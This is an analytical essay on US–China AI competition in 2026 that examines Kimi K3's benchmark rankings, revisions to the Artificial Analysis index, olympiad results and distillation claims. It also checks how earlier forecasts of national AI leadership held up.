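After DeepSeek R1, many people expected another Chinese surprise. thezvi counted ten occasions between R1 and the summer of 2026 that might have caused similar alarm, seven of them releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot. Two more followed in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th, which led Axios to announce the end of America's lead, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

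### The launch and the claims

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model yet, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimates that these contain about 50 billion parameters. Moonshot sold access immediately and promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

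Two rankings drove the reaction. K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding test, which has models build web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also came third on the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from several benchmarks. K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56).

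Axios opened its article with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and quoted the analyst Kim Isenberg, who said that "the entire game has changed". Later, the article noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer models that might restore some distance, and it concluded that America might still push the frontier forward. Moonshot's own announcement, quoted by thezvi, said that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's shares fell 4.4% that day and Nvidia's fell just over 2%, compared with Nvidia's 17% fall after R1.

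K3 was also one of four major launches in eight days, and the other three were American. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies now had a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. Most of the six were American. Fable 5's lead over the next model had shrunk from four points to one, but because of an OpenAI model, not K3.

### How the choice of tests decided the answer

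*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), was the clearest early attempt to measure how far K3 was from the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber tests a few days later. The table compares their results with the rankings that made the news.

| Test | K3's result |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | first |
| 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published | ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
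| Artificial Analysis index | third, three points behind Fable 5 |
| ECI, as scaling01 estimated it | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced mathematics benchmark | behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

Anyone could have used this table in July 2026 to argue that China was ahead, level or half a year behind.

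Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks, of which twelve tested vision, twelve tested agents (models that use tools over many steps), eight tested coding and three tested knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 pointed out that the list had nothing on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long documents, and no serious mathematics. K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks. Its 19 wins against GPT-5.6 Sol were weak evidence that it was the better model, because if two models were equally likely to win each benchmark, a given one would win at least 19 of 35 about 37% of the time. Moonshot also ran every test at its model's maximum effort setting, which uses far more tokens than an ordinary customer would pay for.

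The most useful part of scaling01's article estimates K3's lag on two indexes with the same method. It finds the American record-holders that scored just below and just above K3 and counts the months since each came out. The lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, where K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The projections also differ, since scaling01's trend lines for the two countries cross in 2027 on one index and never cross on the other.

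The indexes differ because they weight tests differently. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot had concentrated on both. The ECI instead weights benchmarks by difficulty. Before Epoch AI had tested K3, scaling01 used its Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3. The ECI calculated from Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's own was 155.5, so K3 did better on the Artificial Analysis tests than its broader ability would suggest. The difference equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

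The ECI estimate was rough, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of progress. But other estimates that covered more than one field were similar. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with six as the best guess, and cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the model before its final stages of training was about eight months behind. Epoch AI's September scores imply a lag of about six months in August.

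The cyber tests showed a wider gap but also progress. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at these tasks in June, had reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and K3 reached step 17. On a separate benchmark of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI warned that their overall estimate was less certain for K3 than for other models because it rested on that one benchmark. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which is right for measuring capability, but the public versions would have done worse.

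In *Import AI 465*, Clark thought K3 had narrowed the gap but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and so is not a neutral judge, but the suspicion fits the table, where K3 did best on the tests that developers see and publish most often.

All of these comparisons left out some of the American companies' models. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview in April in a restricted programme, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, well above K3's. A ranking of publicly available models can therefore understate the position of a country whose companies hold back their strongest models.

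Axios' claim about price also depended on which model K3 was compared with. Axios said K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' tests showed a larger saving, with K3 at $0.94 a task and Opus 4.8 at $1.80, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher and cost only $1.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the kind of Chinese model known for low prices, cost $0.04. By September K3 had lost its price advantage. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, OpenAI's new model on its lowest setting scored 46 at $0.82 a task, while K3 scored 44 at $2.00.

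### Why 57 became 44

K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 57 in July to 44 in September because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, as it did repeatedly in 2026, not because the model had become worse. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The version history in the Artificial Analysis methodology lists the changes to its index. The June edition, v4.1, which was in use when K3 launched, gave agents more weight and replaced several older tests. Artificial Analysis then held back further updates to keep the index stable during the summer's launches. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which scores had reached the ceiling, and added two harder tests of office work. This raised the weight of private tests from 20% to 40%, which the company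 said would make the index harder to game. A second September edition, v4.3, raised that weight to 45% and replaced the main test of work in a computer terminal with a harder one. The October edition, v5, raised the weight of private tests to 60%.

Comparing the same model's scores across editions can separate the effect of new tests from the effect of new models.

| Model | v4.0 (April) | v4.1 (June and July) | v4.3 (September and October) | v5.0 (late October) |
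|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 44 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 55 | 46 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 also come from Artificial Analysis.

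Most of K3's 13-point fall reflects a harder exam, since the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, by ten and twelve points. But the Chinese models in the table lost more than the American ones at every revision. K3 trailed Fable 5 by three points in July and by six in September, although neither model had changed.

K3's distance from the best American model grew from three points to nine over the same period. On this comparison, three of the six extra points came from new tests and three from new models, since Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 where Fable 5 scored 50. The tests explain less of the change if K3 is compared with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 led the index with 63 on 6 August, when Artificial Analysis had made only minor corrections that moved most models by less than a point. K3 must then have been about six points behind it, and in September it was seven behind.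 The American lead had therefore roughly doubled within three weeks of the Axios article, on practically the same tests, because Anthropic had released a better model.

*As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, noted that K3 had dropped from third in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A model can fall that far without any change in its own quality. The same report carried a headline about China closing the gap and quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

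### The October reversal

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described as a further-trained version of K3. It scored 55 on v4.3, fourth among 215 models and two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3 had scored 44 on the same edition, so the gain over three months was 11 points.

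Four days later Artificial Analysis launched v5. K3.1 Pro fell to 46, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, and the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from three points to twelve.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra moved by 13 points, from two ahead to eleven behind. The new edition replaced tests that carried 40% of the index's weight. If those replacements caused the whole shift, Astra's advantage on the new tests must have exceeded its advantage on the old ones by

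13 / 0.40 ≈ 33 percentage points.

Artificial Analysis also revised two tests worth another 25%. If those contributed equally, the figure is 13 / 0.65 = 20 points. Either way, the difference is large and needs an explanation.

Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether the open models had been catching up or the old tests had leaked, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), which drew on Business Insider. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, thought the old ranking had overrated them.

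The private share of the index rose from 20% to 60% between July and October while the gap widened, which fits the suspicion. But other evidence counts against it as a full explanation. AA-Briefcase, the test of office work that Artificial Analysis added in September, is fully private, and in July K3 had the second-highest score recorded on it, behind Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test new in v5, K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 28% (Yang, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 2026). One of the two most heavily weighted additions, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, is public.

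Task difficulty is the more likely cause of the gap. VnExpress reported that the American lead was especially wide on complex scientific tasks. In the UK's cyber tests before K3, Chinese open-weight models had also come closer to the frontier on short, narrow tasks than on long operations with many steps. Leaked questions may have added to the gap, but the published scores cannot show by how much.

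Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the quality of the work in AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to limit any preference that a model has for its own family, but none of the judges is a Chinese model. This could put Chinese models at a disadvantage, though K3's high score on AA-Briefcase suggests that the effect was small in its case.

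### The ranking in December 2026

In early December no Chinese model was in the top ten. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was twelfth.

The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 12 points in late October to 18. Nearly all the change came from new models released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which raised the top score from 58 to 65. Minor corrections raised K3.1 Pro's score by one point.

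Qi said the timing of releases might explain the wider gap, but he leaned towards a deeper cause, that American companies now use their best models to develop the next ones. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which avoids changing exams by tracking capability on one continuous scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched one closed American model on this index within 93 days. That figure is the time taken to match a single model, so it doesn't show that the 18-point gap to the best one has narrowed.

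The claim that America's lead was gone *did not track* over the five months so far. K3 was several months behind on the broadest measures at its launch, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had widened by August. The claim that K3 would be the strongest open-weight model in July *tracked*. Axios was also right that a model need not be the best to win customers, but the evidence on use is thin. VnExpress reported an estimate by Dax Raad, co-founder of the software company OpenCode, that a single Nvidia server rack costing $6–7 million could have handled almost all of DeepSeek's 27 October traffic on OpenRouter, a popular service for accessing models. But OpenRouter is only part of the market, and its traffic excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Being able to do so is the main reason to choose an open-weight model.

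### Perfect scores at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two days to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, had announced full marks for their AI systems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to NDTV.

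A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced scores of 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both systems solved five of the six problems. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

The American score of 35 in 2025 and the Chinese score of 42 in 2026 don't show that China overtook the United States in mathematics, because the problems were different and the American systems were a year older. Comparing the countries would require testing both countries' systems on the same paper on the same date. The contest is better suited to comparing AI with people, as AFP's headline did.

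Even on the same paper, the difference between 35 and 42 is one problem. Suppose that two systems are equally good and each has a 90% chance of solving any given problem. The chance that a system solves all six is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

so about half the time one of the two would get a perfect score and the other would not. A perfect score also sets no upper limit on ability. Once several systems reach 42, the contest can no longer rank them, as happened with ImageNet.

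The scores are consistent with CAISI's April finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was strong at contest mathematics. Contest problems suit training by trial and error because thousands of past examples exist and each solution needs only school mathematics and ingenuity.

Unlike olympiad problems, research mathematics requires specialist knowledge and much longer arguments. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems, the hardest of them close to research level. In July, scaling01 described K3 as "not competitive" on FrontierMath, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had included no comparable test. Huawei and Xiaohongshu did not use K3, so its weakness is not direct evidence about their systems. But it does show that although Chinese developers were clearly strong in contest mathematics by then, their best-known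 model still trailed in research mathematics.

The Olympiad results were better evidence of breadth across Chinese companies. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu had been among the Chinese companies at the top of the general rankings, yet both had teams that could build a system of this quality. The results supported the claim that Chinese companies were in the front rank at contest mathematics, but not any wider claim about who leads in AI.

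### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Qi recounted. In September it described a larger campaign. That same month three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

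In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials answered the complaint by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. Qi noted that the companies Anthropic named had not publicly confirmed the details of its account. Anthropic based the attribution on its own records, and it competes with those companies.

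Accounts differ on how much distillation helped. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A rough calculation supports the second view for the basic model, though the first could still hold for the final stages of training. If an average exchange held 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even exchanges ten times as long would make up only about 1%, too little to replace ordinary training data. They could matter a great deal later, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools, because that stage uses far fewer examples. Qi argued that the most valuable data now are a strong model's records of working through a software task, including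 its failed attempts and corrections.

scaling01 looked for a trace of distillation in the rate of progress and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. The article then listed other explanations that would produce the same curve. Followers know which direction works, developers can train towards well-known tests, and the analysis had picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories. scaling01 did not think the estimate was a particularly good one.

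K3 did well at ordinary coding but much less well at cyberattacks. A commenter quoted by thezvi suggested that Chinese developers find it hard to distil cyber skills because American models refuse to demonstrate them. That would explain the gap, but not why K3 also lagged on FrontierMath, since American models do not refuse to do mathematics. A lack of computing power or of experience with long tasks would explain both weaknesses.

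Distillation therefore makes K3 weaker evidence of independent capability, but still evidence. Distillation can't give a company the ability to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published design changes that it says improved efficiency about 2.5 times compared with K2. Those are the company's own achievements, whatever it learned from Claude. The model's skill at long tasks is harder to credit to Moonshot, because examples from a stronger model would help most there.

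The best test of whether Chinese developers have relied on the outputs of American models would be to see what happens when they lose access. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making those outputs harder to collect, so a widening gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 might suggest that they had. But Washington is also restricting Chinese access to overseas computing power, and a chip shortage would slow the same companies.

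## Forecasts of national leadership made from 2017 to 2024, checked against the record

Some of the people who reacted to these demonstrations also made general forecasts about which country would lead in AI. Most of the famous forecasters expected China to catch up with the United States or overtake it, but a smaller group of researchers doubted that it would.

The test for both groups is the same as for the cases, except that a forecast with a date must match the four measures at that date, and is unresolved until then.

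### Eric Schmidt's three dates

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, took questions at a conference on AI and security. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 date as his own forecast. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising China's 2017 AI plan. He said that China would have caught up by 2020, that "by 2025 they will be better than us", and that it would dominate the AI industries by 2030, then stressed that the Chinese government had said this.

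The plan was more cautious, with a goal for 2025 that "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Schmidt left out "some", and the headline did not mention the Chinese government.

When a listener later asked whether the United States would still dominate in five years, Schmidt gave his own forecast. He assumed that the American lead would last that long but that China would catch up very fast, so that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have overtaken the United States by then.

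The United States was still well ahead when the five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Schmidt correctly predicted that the lead would last but was wrong about parity, so his forecast *partly tracked*.

He was more accurate about talent. He cited the crowd of Chinese computer scientists who came to watch AlphaGo in Wuzhen and the many top places Chinese programmers won in coding contests. He also complained that the United States was refusing entry to gifted people from countries such as Iran. The flow of AI specialists to the United States has since fallen steeply.

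### The targets of China's 2017 plan

China's plan set targets for the size of its "core" AI industry, which officials say it has met easily.

| Year | Target for the core industry, in yuan | Reported size, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 150 billion | 77 billion in the first half, or 303.1 billion for the year, depending on the source |
| 2025 | more than 400 billion | more than 1.2 trillion |
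| 2030 | more than 1 trillion | already passed, on the 2025 figure |

A vice-minister gave the half-year figure for 2020, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020). If the second half had matched the first, the total would have been 154 billion yuan, just over the target. The larger figure came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Xinhua (2021) reported it with a growth rate of 15.1%, which implies an industry of about 263 billion yuan in 2019. But another vice-minister had put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The two official sources therefore differed by a factor of five for 2019, and whether China met its 2020 target depends on which one is used.

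The 2025 result is firmer. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports the minister of industry's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan. That figure probably includes products that the plan's drafters would have called "related" industries, for which they set separate and much larger targets. CAICT's figures for 2024, reported in TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025), allow a stricter count. Applications, a category driven by smartphones, computers and connected cars with AI features, made up 566.5 billion of the total of just over 900 billion yuan. Infrastructure and model software made up the other 341.4 billion. If those two parts had grown as fast in 2025 as in 2024, they would have reached about 514 billion yuan, which is still above the target.

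Revenue measures the size of a market, not a country's rank. The plan's other goals for 2025 were about quality, and some were very easy to meet. One was for "some technologies" to reach a world-leading level, but according to the plan, China already led the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, eight years early. A harder goal was for AI to become the main driving force of industrial upgrading. By the end of 2025, just over 30% of manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to the minister. That is fast growth for a new technology, but it is hard to call AI the main driving force when most of these companies don't use it.

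The plan aims to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with theory, technology and applications all at world-leading levels. It is too early to say whether China will meet that goal. China leads in research volume and in downloads of open-weight models, but not in frontier models. It is still weak in chips, which the plan listed as a weakness in 2017. Euronews (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments argued over Nvidia's chips for most of 2025, until President Trump agreed in December to let the company sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge.

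### Kai-Fu Lee's bet on data

Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018), a review of Kai-Fu Lee's book, opens with the forecast that China would overtake the United States within a decade. Lee explained his reasoning in an October 2018 talk, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018).

Lee argued that AI had seen only one real breakthrough in 62 years, deep learning, and that another might not come soon. If so, success would depend less on a few brilliant scientists than on data and many competent engineers to apply known methods. He thought Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones, and that each user produced three to four times as much data because people in China paid for everything by phone. He concluded that Chinese companies had roughly ten times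 as much data, and therefore better products.

Lee made an explicit exception for a new breakthrough, which he said the United States would probably lead because it had about ten times as many top experts. He also called China "still substantially behind" in the technology. Summaries tended to omit these qualifications. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported a prediction that China could pass the United States in as few as two years.

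The breakthrough came with general-purpose language models. They learned mainly from text, which China's payment and delivery apps did not supply, and training them took far more computing power than the recognition systems Lee had in mind. Events matched Lee's exception for a breakthrough but not his main argument. The Economist had warned in its review that too little comparative data existed to support his claims. His ten-year forecast cannot be fully checked until 2028.

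Lee's forecasts for particular kinds of AI are easier to judge, though not all of them are checkable:

- He told McKinsey that China would lead in "perception AI", which uses cameras and sensors. Face recognition bears this out for the period he was talking about, but China already led there.
- He expected the United States to lead in AI for ordinary businesses for five years or longer. Lee himself still held that view years later, in VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*.
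- He gave Chinese companies a 60–40 advantage in internet AI within five years, according to the investment firm Bowery Capital. No public measure could settle that.

In March 2023 Lee started his own language model company, 01.AI, partly because he feared that Chinese businesses would fall far behind without one. Its Yi-34B was the leading Chinese model by the end of that year, though still well short of GPT-4.

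### Claims that China had already won

By 2020 some American writers were describing a Chinese lead as a fact. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center (2020) said that in several fields, from face recognition to drones, China had become the world's "undisputed No. 1". It dated the change to 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The claim about face recognition was sound, but a British program's victory over a South Korean player was not evidence that Chinese companies had risen. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, a version of the essay in The National Interest, warned that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. The essay was meant as an alarm and called the race one that America "can and must win". Such a warning is hard to judge wrong, because if the danger doesn't arrive, supporters can say that people listened.

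In October 2021, after resigning as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, Nicolas Chaillan told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was already over, according to BusinessLive's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021). His evidence was about his own government. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reported that he had resigned over the slow pace of change in the American military and said that cyber defences in some departments were at "kindergarten level". He may well have been right about these problems, but they are weak evidence about Chinese AI or the private American laboratories that were building the strongest models.

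Chaillan said that the AI race was over, and The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) dismissed the claim within days. ChatGPT appeared 13 months later, and American companies still led in frontier models and compute at the end of 2023, so his statement *did not track* the outcome. His longer-term forecast runs until sometime between 2036 and 2041.

### What the sceptics counted

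Ding built his 2018 index because he thought it was a myth that China was winning. The table shows how he arrived at scores of 17 for China and 33 for the United States. Each figure is a percentage of the world total, averaged where he used more than one indicator.

| Input | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | chip production, funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
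| Data | mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts, papers at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | number of AI companies, investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

To find how much data would have to matter for China to draw level, give it a weight *w* and leave the other inputs at 1. China's other scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the countries are equal when

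48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*,

which gives *w* ≈ 5.2. Ding put it cautiously as more than four times.

The index can also test Lee's claim. If China had ten times America's data, its share in the data row would be 55 instead of 20, and its average would rise to about 26, still well below 33. Even someone who accepted everything Lee said about data should therefore have doubted that China's data advantage outweighed its shortage of chips, unless they thought data was far more important than the other inputs.

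The index measures data crudely, by counting phone users, and its chip production figures cover all semiconductors, not only those used for AI. But hardware was the widest gap in the table, and Ding judged that catching up "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Huawei's share of the world's AI computing capacity was still small at the end of 2025.

Chinese leaders heard much the same from Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose lecture to the Standing Committee of China's legislature is translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). He said that China published the most AI papers but ranked 34th in how often they were cited, after adjusting for field. By the Academy's standard, the United States had 1,325 high-quality papers and China had 248. No Chinese company was among the top ten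 in a ranking of more than 100 AI chip makers. Tan said Washington's ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had shown the danger of depending on imported chips.

Tan also said that after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the Chinese public wrongly came to think that AI could do anything, and local governments and investors "swarmed like bees" into the field. He still thought China could become the global front-runner.

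Some of Tan's evidence was weak. He cited LinkedIn's count of 850,000 AI professionals in the United States and just over 50,000 in China, a ratio of 17 to one. Ding's source for AI experts gave a ratio of two to one. LinkedIn probably missed many people in China, and Ding's source counted only employees of AI companies. Tan also quoted an Oxford estimate that China's capabilities were about half of America's. That estimate is almost certainly Ding's index, so their agreement on that point is not independent.

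An April 2019 article, which Boston Global Forum reposted under a headline about China's failure to win the AI race, cited several sceptics. One of them, the consultant Georg Stieler, argued that success in face recognition would not carry over to driverless cars or factories, where the needs are more specific. The article also reported that in 2017 Chinese AI start-ups raised nearly $5 billion in venture funding from 19 deals, while American ones raised $4.4 billion from 155. The average deal was about $260 million in China and $28 million in the United States, so much of the Chinese money went to a handful of companies.

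### Which evidence went with accuracy

| Who and when | Claim | Evidence offered | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017 | American lead for five years, then possibly parity | scientists at the AlphaGo match, coding contests, China's plan | *partly tracked*: the lead lasted, parity did not arrive |
| Ding, 2018 | China has about half of America's capabilities | chips, data, research, companies | *tracked* on who led |
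| Lee, 2018 | China ahead in applying AI, and ahead overall within a decade | users' data, engineers, company values | *partly tracked* on applications; the rest is open until 2028 |
| Tan, 2018 | a large gap in basic research, chips and top talent | papers, citations, chip rankings | *tracked*, though the research gap later closed |
| Stieler and others, 2019 | the United States still in front | chips, research, talent, funding | *tracked* on who led |
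| Belfer Center, 2020 | China already first in several fields | face recognition, financial technology, drones | *tracked* for face recognition |
| Chaillan, 2021 | the race is over | slow reform in the American military | *did not track* |
| Ding and Xiao, 2023 | the best Chinese language models not far behind | parameter counts, benchmark scores | *partly tracked*: the lag reached 14 months in 2024, then shortened |

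Forecasters who counted chips were right about which country led, while those who relied on contests and famous products were right mainly about the fields those contests and products belonged to. Ding, a careful researcher, forecast more accurately from chips and investment in 2018 than from parameter counts and benchmark scores in 2023.

But this is a small sample, and the sceptics had the easier task because the United States was ahead when they wrote, and a leader is usually still ahead two years later. Lee also relied more on users' data, which can be measured, than on showcases, and he overrated the importance of that data.

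The optimists were also right that China's lag would shrink, and it is now much shorter than it was in early 2024. The sceptics in the table were accurate about the present gap, but none of them forecast how fast it would close.

They underrated Chinese talent in particular. The 2019 article reported that 62% of recent graduates in the field from four leading Chinese universities had gone to the United States and only 31% had stayed in China. Ding thought that top American universities gave the United States a structural advantage. Both points were reasonable, but far fewer specialists now move to the United States, and DeepSeek built R1 with a mostly home-grown team. Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology, was more careful in the same article, saying that China could become a major leader in talent and that it was too early to tell.

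Some later scepticism about Lee's forecasts was less well founded. Early in 2025 The Wire China reviewed them and called China's record in generative AI "notably underwhelming". It quoted Arun Sundararajan, a business professor, as saying that the United States was dominating in both products and influential research. He was right about products, but Chinese researchers were by then producing a large share of the most cited AI papers, and DeepSeek released R1 that January.

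### Forecasts still to be tested

The clearest open forecast about models comes from the State of AI Report, a yearly review by investors and researchers. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index. Wins on a narrow task don't count, which rules out Kimi K3's first place in Arena's coding test in July. The lead must survive routine updates, which is also sensible given how far Kimi K3.1 Pro fell in October when the tests changed. No Chinese model led the Artificial Analysis index in early December, so the forecast had not come true there.

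One of scaling01's two projections has China drawing level with the United States in 2027, so it also can't be checked yet. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index has widened since July, and that trend would have to reverse sharply for the projection to come true.

A more modest test is how long Chinese developers take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. It scores about 161 on Epoch AI's index by scaling01's estimate, and the best Chinese model had 157 in August. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a Chinese model would gain the remaining four points in about three and a half months, around the end of November. If none reaches that score until March 2027, Chinese developers will have taken eleven months to match Mythos, and the lag will have grown.

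Forecasts about AI use are harder to check. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to MERICS's *China's next five-year bet*, which treats the targets as aspirations. No one can check progress until officials define penetration. Lee now makes the more modest forecast that China will dominate consumer AI applications and robot manufacturing within years, while the United States will keep its lead in research and in AI for businesses.

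National leadership in AI depends heavily on inputs that headline demonstrations don't show. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* names hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. If Chinese companies get enough good chips, through imports or from Huawei, cheap and plentiful electricity will matter much more, and the forecasts for 2030 will look less optimistic.

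## What separated the informative demonstrations from the rest

The table below collects the verdicts on the eleven demonstrations that led people to a conclusion about a country or its leading company. Google's Bard is missing because its wrong answer made people doubt a company, not a country. The last column gives the verdict on the claim as worded in the second column. The four columns in between show whether the country's position on each measure matched what the claim implied, over about two years where the record allows. A dash means the measure had no comparable data or did not yet apply.

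| Demonstration | Claim | Compute | Talent | Deployment | Frontier models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | The West is ahead of China | yes | partly | – | – | *tracked* |
| ImageNet wins, 2015–17 | Chinese teams are in the front rank at image recognition | no | yes | – | – | *tracked* |
| Face recognition tests, 2017–18 | Chinese AI leads the world | no | partly | yes, at home | – | *partly tracked* |
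| Reading test, 2018 | China is level in language AI | no | partly | – | no | *did not track* |
| Wu Dao 2.0, 2021 | China has overtaken OpenAI and Google | no | partly | no | no | *did not track* |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | The United States is far ahead | yes | partly | partly | yes | *tracked* |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | Baidu is close to GPT-4 | no | partly | partly | no | *did not track* |
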